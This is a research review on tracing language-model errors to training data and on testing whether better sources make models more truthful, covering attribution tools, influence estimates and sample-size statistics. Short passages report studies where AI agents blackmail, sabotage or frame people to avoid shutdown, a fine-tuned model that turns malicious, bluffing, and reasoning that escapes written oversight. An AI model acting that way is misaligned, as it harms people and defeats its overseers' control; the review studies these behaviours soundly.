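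Good records can also protect a developer that acquired its text lawfully. Anthropic's legal position depended on whether it had bought or pirated its books, so proof of purchase could be very valuable. For the same reason, developers with the most doubtful sources have the strongest incentive to keep poor records. When the AI Accountability Lab examined the EU summaries in August, none mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

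## Tracing an answer back to the training text

When a model gives a false answer, an auditor has to find the text it may have come from. Good records help the auditor trace a page to its origin, but only after someone has found the page. One well-documented case shows how far investigators can get without access to the training text.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in about 22 scientific papers but means nothing, unlike "scanning electron microscopy", which is a standard laboratory technique. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for comments on research (Retraction Watch, 2025). Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then searched Google Scholar and found more examples, mostly by authors from Iran.

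Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article published in 1959. "Vegetative" in the left column sits beside "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page would join them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, identified this scanning error in two papers from the 1950s. They also found evidence of a second origin, in translation from Farsi. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. The publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in one paper to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits the translation theory.

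Pages that share an unusual error usually have a common ancestor, but here two unrelated errors apparently produced the same phrase.

To find out whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Witzenberger told Freethink that the difference between versions gave a rough date for when the phrase entered the training data (*AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*). The team then compared what it knew about each model's training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely route.

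That last step is an inference, because the team couldn't search GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 is also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, so GPT-2 might have failed to learn a rare phrase that was in its training text. The tests don't show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from the old scans, the Iranian papers or something else. Magazinov also suspected that fraudulent authors had copied the phrase from machine-written text. This could explain some recent papers but not those from 2017 and 2019, which are older than GPT-3.

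### Searching for the same words

An auditor with access to the training corpus can search it for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for AI2's open models. For one of these models, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens.

The program first finds the runs of words in the answer that also appear in the training text, ignoring any that continue past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match. For speed, it uses a suffix array, the alphabetical list of text positions that also helps with deduplication. From each starting point in the answer, it looks up where the remaining text would fall in the list. The longest match is always next to that position, so the program needs only one lookup per starting point in each part of the index.

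Most matches are ordinary phrases. To find the distinctive ones, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. A short run of rare tokens can therefore outrank a longer run of common ones. Three tokens that each make up 0.001 percent of the corpus give a product of $10^{-15}$, which is lower than the $10^{-12}$ given by six tokens that each make up 1 percent.

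The program then retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that gives extra weight to rare words they share with the question and answer. In a test on 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. With earlier settings, a human judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.90 out of 3 and the top five an average of 1.43, so many results were only loosely related.

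In one example, a model connected Seattle's Space Needle with the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the clause and listed documents that contained it. For most pretraining documents, a user can open the original web address and judge whether the site is reliable. This is less useful for widely copied claims because OLMoTrace picks the ten documents it shows at random. If 1,000 pages contain the same words and only one is the original, the user has a 1 percent chance of seeing it.

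Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. An exact search also misses paraphrases, so it can fail to find the real source. A model can even produce a passage word for word when its training text did not contain that exact passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a model that completed much of a passage after being fine-tuned on deliberately garbled examples containing only fragments of it.

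### Estimating a document's influence

An influence estimate predicts how an answer would change if the developer removed one document and retrained the model. Retraining once for each of several hundred million documents is impossible, so researchers approximate the effect from the finished model:

$$I(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

Here $L(d)$ is the model's loss on document $d$, and $L(q)$ is its loss on the answer to question $q$. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that makes the document more likely also makes the answer more likely, and the document gets a high score. The term $H^{-1}$ corrects for the loss being much more sensitive to some weights than to others.

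*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its training corpus, C4. The method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 and scales all gradients to the same length so that long passages don't dominate the results. The index still takes up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens, about 60 times as much disk space per token as OLMoTrace uses.

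To test TrackStar, the researchers checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages for each of 5,415 facts stated that fact. They also trained the model for one more step on each of these passages and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
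| Text embeddings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The passages with the most influence often didn't state the fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, a training step on sentences that stated the fact raised the probability by 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for the sentences TrackStar selected.

An example suggests why. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different man, a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city because Alemayehu is an Ethiopian first name. Other results were irrelevant. The top passage for the question of where Cadillac was founded advertised a comics podcast. TrackStar found supporting passages more often for larger models and for those with more training, so stronger models may rely more on text that states the fact.

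Chang and colleagues also examined 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5 percent of them, the top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct in another sense, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". A much larger share of the passages matched only part of a name or one of the two things in the question, which suggests that the model was guessing.

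If other models behave the same way, correcting false statements in a corpus would remove only a minority of their errors. But TrackStar found a supporting passage for only about half of the true facts, so it probably missed the sources of some copied mistakes too. The model was also weak by current standards, answering 32.4 percent of the full set of questions correctly, and a stronger model might guess less often.

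### Training a model to name its source

Searches and influence estimates work on a finished model. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these methods with markers that a developer adds before training. Markers can give a more definite answer, but the developer has to plan for them. They resemble the source labels used to improve learning, except that the model has to produce the label itself.

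Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each document an identifier and trained a model to cite it. They used 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in only one document. An identifier such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" combined the first letters of the surnames in the document. They further pretrained the model on this text, then used some of the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the others.

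The model could cite documents that it had not practiced citing, with what Khalifa and colleagues call reasonable accuracy, but direct citation did not work when the identifier appeared only at the end of each document. The model also needed to train on several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders, much as in the earlier biography experiments. When several documents shared one training sequence, the researchers had to keep the model from linking an identifier to facts from a neighboring document.

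Real facts usually appear in more than one document. A model trained this way on the four Norvale pages could learn four identifiers for the heating survey and might cite the blog post as readily as the official report.

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser marker, the name of a dataset. Each training example appeared in two forms, one ordinary and the other with a debug token at the start and the dataset's tag at the end. When a developer adds the debug token to a question, the model gives its answer followed by a tag. In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models and five datasets, on subjects from medicine to invented authors, the tag identified the correct dataset about 96 percent of the time.

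That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that read only the output was right about 98 percent of the time. The five datasets were evidently easy to tell apart, so a model could name the right one by recognizing the subject, without any information about where it had learned the answer.

Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out by turning two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. Their models still identified the source accurately, while nearly all the comparison methods failed on one dataset. But the models were also given the question, which could reveal the subject. A harder test would use datasets that cover the same subject but disagree, such as official statistics and blog posts about them.

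### Tests with known answers

To measure how well tracing works, researchers need answers whose source they already know. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They trained nine models further on these articles and then asked the models questions about the articles. A tracing method succeeded if its top ten results included the right article or a valid variant of it. The collection also contained decoys, which covered the same subject in similar words but lacked the fact in question.

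The table gives success rates in percent. The middle column gives the rate for the best of eleven text searches for each model and type of question. The last column gives the rate for a small network that the researchers trained on answers with known sources.

| Type of question | Best text search | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
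| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

An auditor of a real corpus has few answers with known sources to train such a network on, so the results from the text searches are more realistic. Even those are probably optimistic, because a web corpus has billions of documents and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which of the eleven searches would work best.

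The test suggests that searching for the question and answer together works better than searching for the answer alone. For plain questions to Llama 3.1 8B, one search tool found the right article 33.3 percent of the time with both and 4.3 percent of the time with only the answer. Many answers are only a few words long and match thousands of pages.

Facts repeated across many documents are especially hard for influence methods to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. On one task, the influence method TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10 percent when 50 did. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70 to 45 percent. BM25 did well throughout,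 largely because the invented names were easy search terms.

Part of the problem is that these methods average over a whole document, although only a few tokens in it state the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence:

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L', \qquad L' = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size, so a fact that the model has learned well leaves only a faint trace. Yu and colleagues replaced $L$ with $L'$ and scored each document by its ten strongest tokens. Across six methods, this raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

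The meaning of a high rank therefore depends on the method. In a text search, it shows that a passage resembles the answer, while in an influence estimate, it suggests that the document pushed the model toward the answer, whether or not the document supports it. Neither result proves that the model would have answered differently without the document, since another copy might have had the same effect. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

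### Auditing a false answer

Suppose a model, asked about Norvale, answers, "A survey of 250 households found that one in eight Norvale homes couldn't afford heating in winter 2020–21." An auditor with access to the corpus could trace this answer as follows.

1. Ask the question several times in different words. Details that change from one answer to the next are more likely to be guesses.
2. Search for the rarest runs of words. "One in eight Norvale homes" leads to the 2023 blog post.
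3. Search for the claim in other words, using the question and answer together and other forms of the number, such as "12 percent". This finds the newspaper story and the official report.
4. Group the results by common ancestor, using links, citations and shared errors. All the pages go back to one survey.
5. Date the results and set aside any from after the model's training cutoff. A later page can't be the source, and its author may have copied the claim from a model.
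6. Find the original and look for corrections. The statistics office now gives the figure as 9 percent.

The auditor should then judge each part of the answer separately. The sample of 250 households is correct and comes from the official report. "One in eight" repeats the office's uncorrected error. The claim that the survey measured what people could afford is a blend, because it attaches the blogger's mistake to the official sample, and no page combines the two.

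| What the search finds | Likely explanation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A page from before the cutoff with the same false claim | The model repeated an error | Correct or remove the page and its copies |
| The parts of the claim on different pages, never together | The model blended sources | Add text that states the correct connection |
| No page with the claim or its distinctive parts | The model invented it, or the search missed the source | Search more widely, then train the model to express doubt |

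A matching page is weak evidence of copying when the claim is short, because a corpus of billions of pages contains many plausible wrong answers by chance. The auditor can check how likely a chance match is by searching for wrong answers that the model didn't give, such as "one in seven Norvale homes". If those turn up just as often, the match is little evidence of copying. An odd shared detail, such as a nonsense phrase, is much better evidence.

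Most of these steps require access to the training text. A company with a closed model could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own corpus, but outsiders can only search public web archives instead, or compare versions of the model, as Snoswell and colleagues did.

### Removing the traced documents

Yu and colleagues went further than most tracing studies by retraining a model after removing the documents that each method ranked highest. They used an existing set of facts with known sources to measure how much the model's factual accuracy dropped. When they removed the most documents, accuracy dropped by 8 percent with the standard version of TRAK and 40 percent with the corrected loss. For EK-FAC, the best method, the drop rose from 30 to 46 percent with both changes.

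This shows that tracing can find documents that affect a model's answers, but the model apparently still gave many correct answers without the documents most likely to support them. Making a model lose true facts, as this experiment did, is also different from correcting a false belief. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers traced a false belief in a large pretrained model to its sources, removed them and retrained the model.

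Removing most of the copies may achieve little. In the earlier experiment on 40 false facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate of belief by only 4 points. If removing documents reverses the effect of adding them, an auditor who deleted 400 of the 500 would lower the rate by only 4 points. Mo and colleagues also state that deleting individual examples often leaves some of their effect, though they did not test this.

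Developers can also suppress a source without retraining. In DebugLM, a developer puts a dataset's tag in front of a question, and the model refuses to answer if the question belongs to that dataset. Refusal rates were close to 100 percent for the chosen dataset and close to zero for the others. But the model still contains what it learned, and the method is crude, because blocking one wrong figure means refusing every question that resembles its dataset.

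Adding a correction may work better than deletion, but influence scores don't show which text to add. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. Deletion can also remove corrections. Snoswell and colleagues note that a simple filter dropping every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would also drop their own article explaining the mistake.

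## Testing whether better sources made the model more truthful

To test whether rebuilding a corpus around original sources made a model more truthful, a developer needs to compare two groups of models that differ only in where their training text came from. The comparison can show whether models trained on the rebuilt corpus make fewer false statements overall and whether they more readily answer "I don't know."

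### Setting up a fair comparison

In the experiment outlined earlier, one model would learn a set of facts from originals and another would learn the same facts from web copies, with equal numbers of tokens and exposures. The two corpora should also have the same proportions of topics such as medicine and law, and the models should have the same size and training settings.

Each corpus needs several training runs with different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing it produces a slightly different model from the same text. Comparing these models shows how much truthfulness can vary by chance alone.

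Both groups also need identical fine-tuning, since a model that has only been pretrained mostly continues text and rarely declines a question. Which model writes the fine-tuning answers also matters. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, the traits remained when the prompts were removed from the fine-tuning data but disappeared when a different model wrote the answers to them.

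The questions should be new, because questions that leaked into the training text could favor either corpus. The graders shouldn't know which model gave an answer. Four kinds of question would separate the possible effects. The examples are invented.

| Kind of question | Example | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and copies agree | In which winter did Norvale survey its heating? | One set of texts teaches facts better |
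| The copies are wrong or incomplete | What share of households had no heating? | Errors passed from copies to the model |
| Both corpora contain the same text on the subject | When did a town elsewhere open its library? | Better sources changed answers on other subjects |
| Neither corpus has the answer | What was Norvale's figure ten years earlier? | A change in how often the model guesses |

The library question is easy to leave out, but it shows whether a model has learned better facts or has become more truthful in general.

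### More correct answers and more bluffing

A model can gain accuracy and bluff more at the same time. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions:

| Training text | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of all not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 400 | 240 | 360 | 40% |
| Originals | 450 | 385 | 165 | 70% |

The model trained on originals is 5 points more accurate, but it also makes 145 more false statements. It may not have learned anything extra. It attempted 195 more questions, and if a quarter of those attempts were lucky guesses, they would account for about 49 of its 50 additional correct answers. The tester can check this by asking both models every question again and requiring an answer each time. If the two models then score the same, the apparent gain came from guessing.

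The last column, which can be called the guess rate, can also mislead. A model with 400 correct answers, 300 wrong answers and 300 refusals has a guess rate of 50 percent. If it learns to correctly answer 100 of the questions it used to decline, its guess rate rises to 60 percent, even though it still gives 300 wrong answers. Testers should therefore publish all three counts.

Calibration needs its own measure, commonly the Brier score, which is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence scores 0.24. A model that is right 70 percent of the time but always reports 95 percent confidence scores 0.27, so the more accurate model has the worse score.

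Honesty is the hardest of the four to test. The MASK procedure described in the first section compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. This comparison works only if the neutral answer is stable. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When misleading context was added, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. In one case, the model consistently gave the right name for a Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, then switched to another mathematician when other agents in the conversation agreed on that name.

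A tester who saw only the second answer might record a lie, but the model may simply have been persuaded. Asking neutrally again after the pressure would help to tell these apart. So would questions about related facts. Xu and colleagues score a fact by

$$S = p_0 \left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m\right)^{1/m}$$

where $p_0$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the same for $m$ related questions. Among facts that Qwen2.5 had always answered correctly, wrong answers from other agents lowered accuracy by 16.0 points for the 35 percent with the highest scores and by 25.7 points for the 35 percent with the lowest. A model that learned Norvale's figure from the full report would also have met the sample size and the dates. Its answer might hold up better under pressure for that reason, which is something the matched experiment could test.

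Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check on honesty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Current commercial models can rank high in accuracy and still guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In its October article on Gemini 4 Carbon, the firm gave rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In its overall index,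 Artificial Analysis (2026) counts accuracy and avoidance of guessing separately and gives accuracy twice the weight.

We can't tell whether Google has better sources, because the companies don't disclose their corpora in enough detail to compare them, and they fine-tune their models differently. A developer can lower the guess rate a great deal by rewarding a model for declining questions, without changing the pretraining text. Later training also affects honesty under pressure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise fine-tuning methods to reduce deception and nine other faults. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used.

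### How many questions and how many runs

Most of the gains from better text reported so far are a few points or less, so the test has to be large. Suppose one model would answer 42 percent of all suitable questions correctly and the other 40 percent. The tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 percent risk of finding one where none exists. If each model gets its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is

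$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and 7.85 reflects the chosen error rates. With 0.42 and 0.40, the fraction is 0.4836 divided by 0.0004, and $n$ is about 9,500.

Giving both models the same questions is much more efficient, because questions that both get right or both get wrong then contribute no noise. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy, the number of shared questions is approximately

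$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the models disagree on a tenth of the questions, one of them alone is right on 6 percent and the other alone on 4 percent. The tester then needs about 2,000 questions. The saving shrinks as disagreement grows:

| Questions that only one model gets right | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 30% | 5,900 |
| 48% (the models' results are unrelated) | 9,500 |

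Models trained separately on different text could easily disagree on more than a tenth of the questions, so a small pilot should measure this share, $d$, before anyone writes thousands of them.

Even if two models' results differ on only 10 percent of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the test can reliably detect only differences in score of about 3.1 points or more. At 20 percent, that limit rises to 4.4 points. The 3.3-point gain from using web addresses as labels is just above the first limit and below the second.

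Questions from the same document are also less informative than questions from different documents, since a model that missed the document will tend to fail all of them. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the tester needs 2.2 times as many questions, or about 4,400 instead of 2,000.

None of this covers variation between training runs. Ten thousand questions can establish that one particular model beats another, but the reason might be a lucky seed. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores among runs on the same corpus, and each corpus gets $r$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

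$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$, the standard deviation between training runs, is 1 point. With one run per corpus, the standard error of the difference between corpora is 1.4 points, so a 2-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. An 80 percent chance of detecting that gap would require five or six runs per corpus, even with unlimited questions.

This is affordable for small models. Training 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens, as Kandpal and colleagues did for their corpus comparison, takes roughly 200 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU at 40 percent of its peak speed, so twelve runs would take about 2,400 hours. But models this small answer few questions correctly and are poor subjects for tests of honesty. A research group with a fixed budget has to choose between many runs of a weak model and a few of a strong one. It could use many small runs to settle whether copied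 errors reach the model's answers, and save the larger runs for testing honesty.

### Imitated falsehoods and kinds of author

The idea that training text can make a model untruthful goes back to TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021. They wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, a model that imitates the web may say that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The researchers called such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them.

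The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt meant to encourage truthful answers, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones but did better than them on ordinary trivia questions with a similar form, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the errors, not the phrasing of the questions.

TruthfulQA is a poor tool for today's developers, even apart from the leaks described earlier. It counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that never answered anything would score 100 percent unless the tester also checked whether the answers were informative. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the original multiple-choice version about 80 percent of the time without using the question. Evans and colleagues have since released a version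 with two options per question to reduce this problem.

A model can give the true answer in one context and the popular one in another, which misconceptions alone can't explain. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Nitish Joshi, Javier Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation. Authors in a corpus who are right about one subject tend to be right about others and to write in similar styles, so a model can predict text better by inferring which kind of author is writing. If a question reads like a health forum post, the model would then give a forum user's answer, even if it had also learned the doctor's.

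As evidence from real models, the researchers reported that a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activations, before the model began to answer, whether the answer would be truthful. They also reported that fine-tuning a model on true answers to some questions made it more truthful on unrelated ones. They then trained small models on arithmetic written by invented authors, some of whom consistently used the wrong meaning for certain operators. These models extended truthful behavior to a new operator only if the truthful authors in the training text were truthful across operators, so that they formed a recognizable group.

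Both results from real models have a simpler explanation. Most TruthfulQA questions have an obvious answer that is wrong, so a model fine-tuned on some of them may learn to reject the obvious answer on any subject. Later work gives the author-type hypothesis more support. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in one narrow area, such as health or car maintenance, and it began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They found a pattern in the model's activations that was typical of morally dubious characters and helped control the change. However, their model seems to have picked up a malicious character, while most errors on the web come from people who are merely mistaken.

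*Believe It or Not* gives evidence against the hypothesis, since crediting false documents to respected institutions hardly changed how far a model believed them. The hypothesis could still be true if models recognize kinds of author by style and track record and rely little on names. The matched experiment tests this more directly with questions on subjects where both corpora have the same text. If training on originals teaches a model to write like a careful author, the model should do better on those questions too. If it improves only on the heating survey and other facts whose text differed, it has learned better facts and nothing more general.

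### Facts the model did not know

The fine-tuning study with Wikipedia text suggested that training a model on true facts it never learned in pretraining might teach it to guess. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues had already tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked Google's PaLM 2 each question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about other facts it had previously answered correctly. Stopping training early avoided most of these mistakes, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. The most useful training examples were facts the model got right only some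 of the time.

A related study by Katie Kang and colleagues, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), found that a model responds to unfamiliar questions much like the answers it was fine-tuned to give to other questions it found unfamiliar. When those answers were "I don't know", the model tended to decline new questions outside its knowledge.

Unknown facts can also distort the comparison of corpora. Two models pretrained on different text learn different facts, so the same fine-tuning questions could contain 10 percent unknown facts for one model and 25 percent for the other. Fine-tuning would then train the second model to guess more often, and the tester might attribute the resulting errors to its pretraining sources. The tester could avoid most of this problem by choosing fine-tuning questions from subjects on which the two corpora are identical,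 but should still measure the share of unknown facts for each model.

### Documents about how a model should behave

Anthropic has tried to use documents to influence a model's behavior directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They mainly used fictional dilemmas as tests, in which an AI agent can pursue its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

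The researchers generated stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They trained a base model on this text as in pretraining, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. Training on a large collection of such text cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

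Training on examples close to the test gave a less convincing improvement. About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Rewriting the answers to include ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 percent, but training on test-like cases did not improve scores on separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on an audit.

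Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on documents with models trained on the same documents converted into conversations, in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the document's content. The models trained on documents recalled facts about the constitution better and made up fewer. The researchers suspect that a model trained on the conversations may learn the facts but also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. This is much the same mechanism as in Gekhman's experiment, and it suggests that new facts are better taught through documents before fine-tuning begins.

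The results also give some support to the author-type hypothesis, if it is extended from authors to characters. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one dilemma when the AI had a name other than Claude, apparently because the model then relied on what it had learned about fictional AIs in pretraining. But even after training on the documents, the models described their own views differently depending on whether they were asked what "you" think or what Claude thinks.

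These findings do not extend easily to provenance. Language models wrote the documents, so the documents' effect came from what they described and not from an original source. The main tests measured misconduct, and a model that refuses to commit blackmail may still invent statistics. The effect may also be less general than the best results suggest. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw this with the test-like examples. A developer who hopes that careful sources will make a model honest should therefore test its honesty on subjects and in situations unlike those in the training text.

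### Sources the model reads while answering

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so their reliability also depends on how they treat sources in the prompt. A model trained on excellent text can still repeat false claims from a bad page in its prompt. Testers should ask the same questions with and without documents, and report the scores separately.

*The SMeL Test* gives models invented documents in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Wikipedia, 4chan and a fan fiction site, each labeled with a web address. All the agencies, crimes and disasters in them are fictional, so a model can't answer from memory. The instructions tell it to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction.

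| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Give Britannica's answer when fan fiction contradicts it | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summarize both without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The models usually followed Britannica, so they could evidently tell the sources apart. They failed when the bad source was the only one with an answer. While producing one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not factual, but it still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

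The researchers suggest pretraining with source labels as a possible remedy, but nobody seems to have run the test on a model trained that way. A group could train one model with web addresses and one without, then give both the test. This would be a better measure of trust in sources than school science questions are.

Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models conflicting tables and found a clear ranking of sources. Government bodies came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behavior in 38 of 195 cases, so testers should observe how a model uses sources instead of asking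 it which are more credible.

Repetition overrides this ranking, as the first section described. Models mostly preferred a repeated table with no named source to a single table with one. If a search assistant found Norvale's old figure of 12 percent on three web pages and 9 percent on the official page, it could well settle on 12. Models could also answer that the question couldn't be answered, but few did, even when neither table had a source and nothing favored either one.

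Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition, using the loss

$$L = 0.2\, D(f_t(u) \,\|\, f_s(u)) + 0.8\, D(f_t(u) \,\|\, f_s(r))$$

Here $f_t$ is the original model, $f_s$ is the copy in training, $u$ is a prompt without repetition and $r$ is the same prompt with one table repeated. $D$ measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from the original's. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 78 to 79 percent in two comparisons that used types of source not included in the training.

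The method preserves the original model's ranking of sources, even where it favors unreliable ones. It would stop three reposts from overriding the statistics office's figure, but if the office had not yet corrected its page, the model would still answer 12 percent. A search assistant also shouldn't ignore independent confirmations of a claim, so it needs lineage information about the pages it retrieves, just as a corpus builder does.
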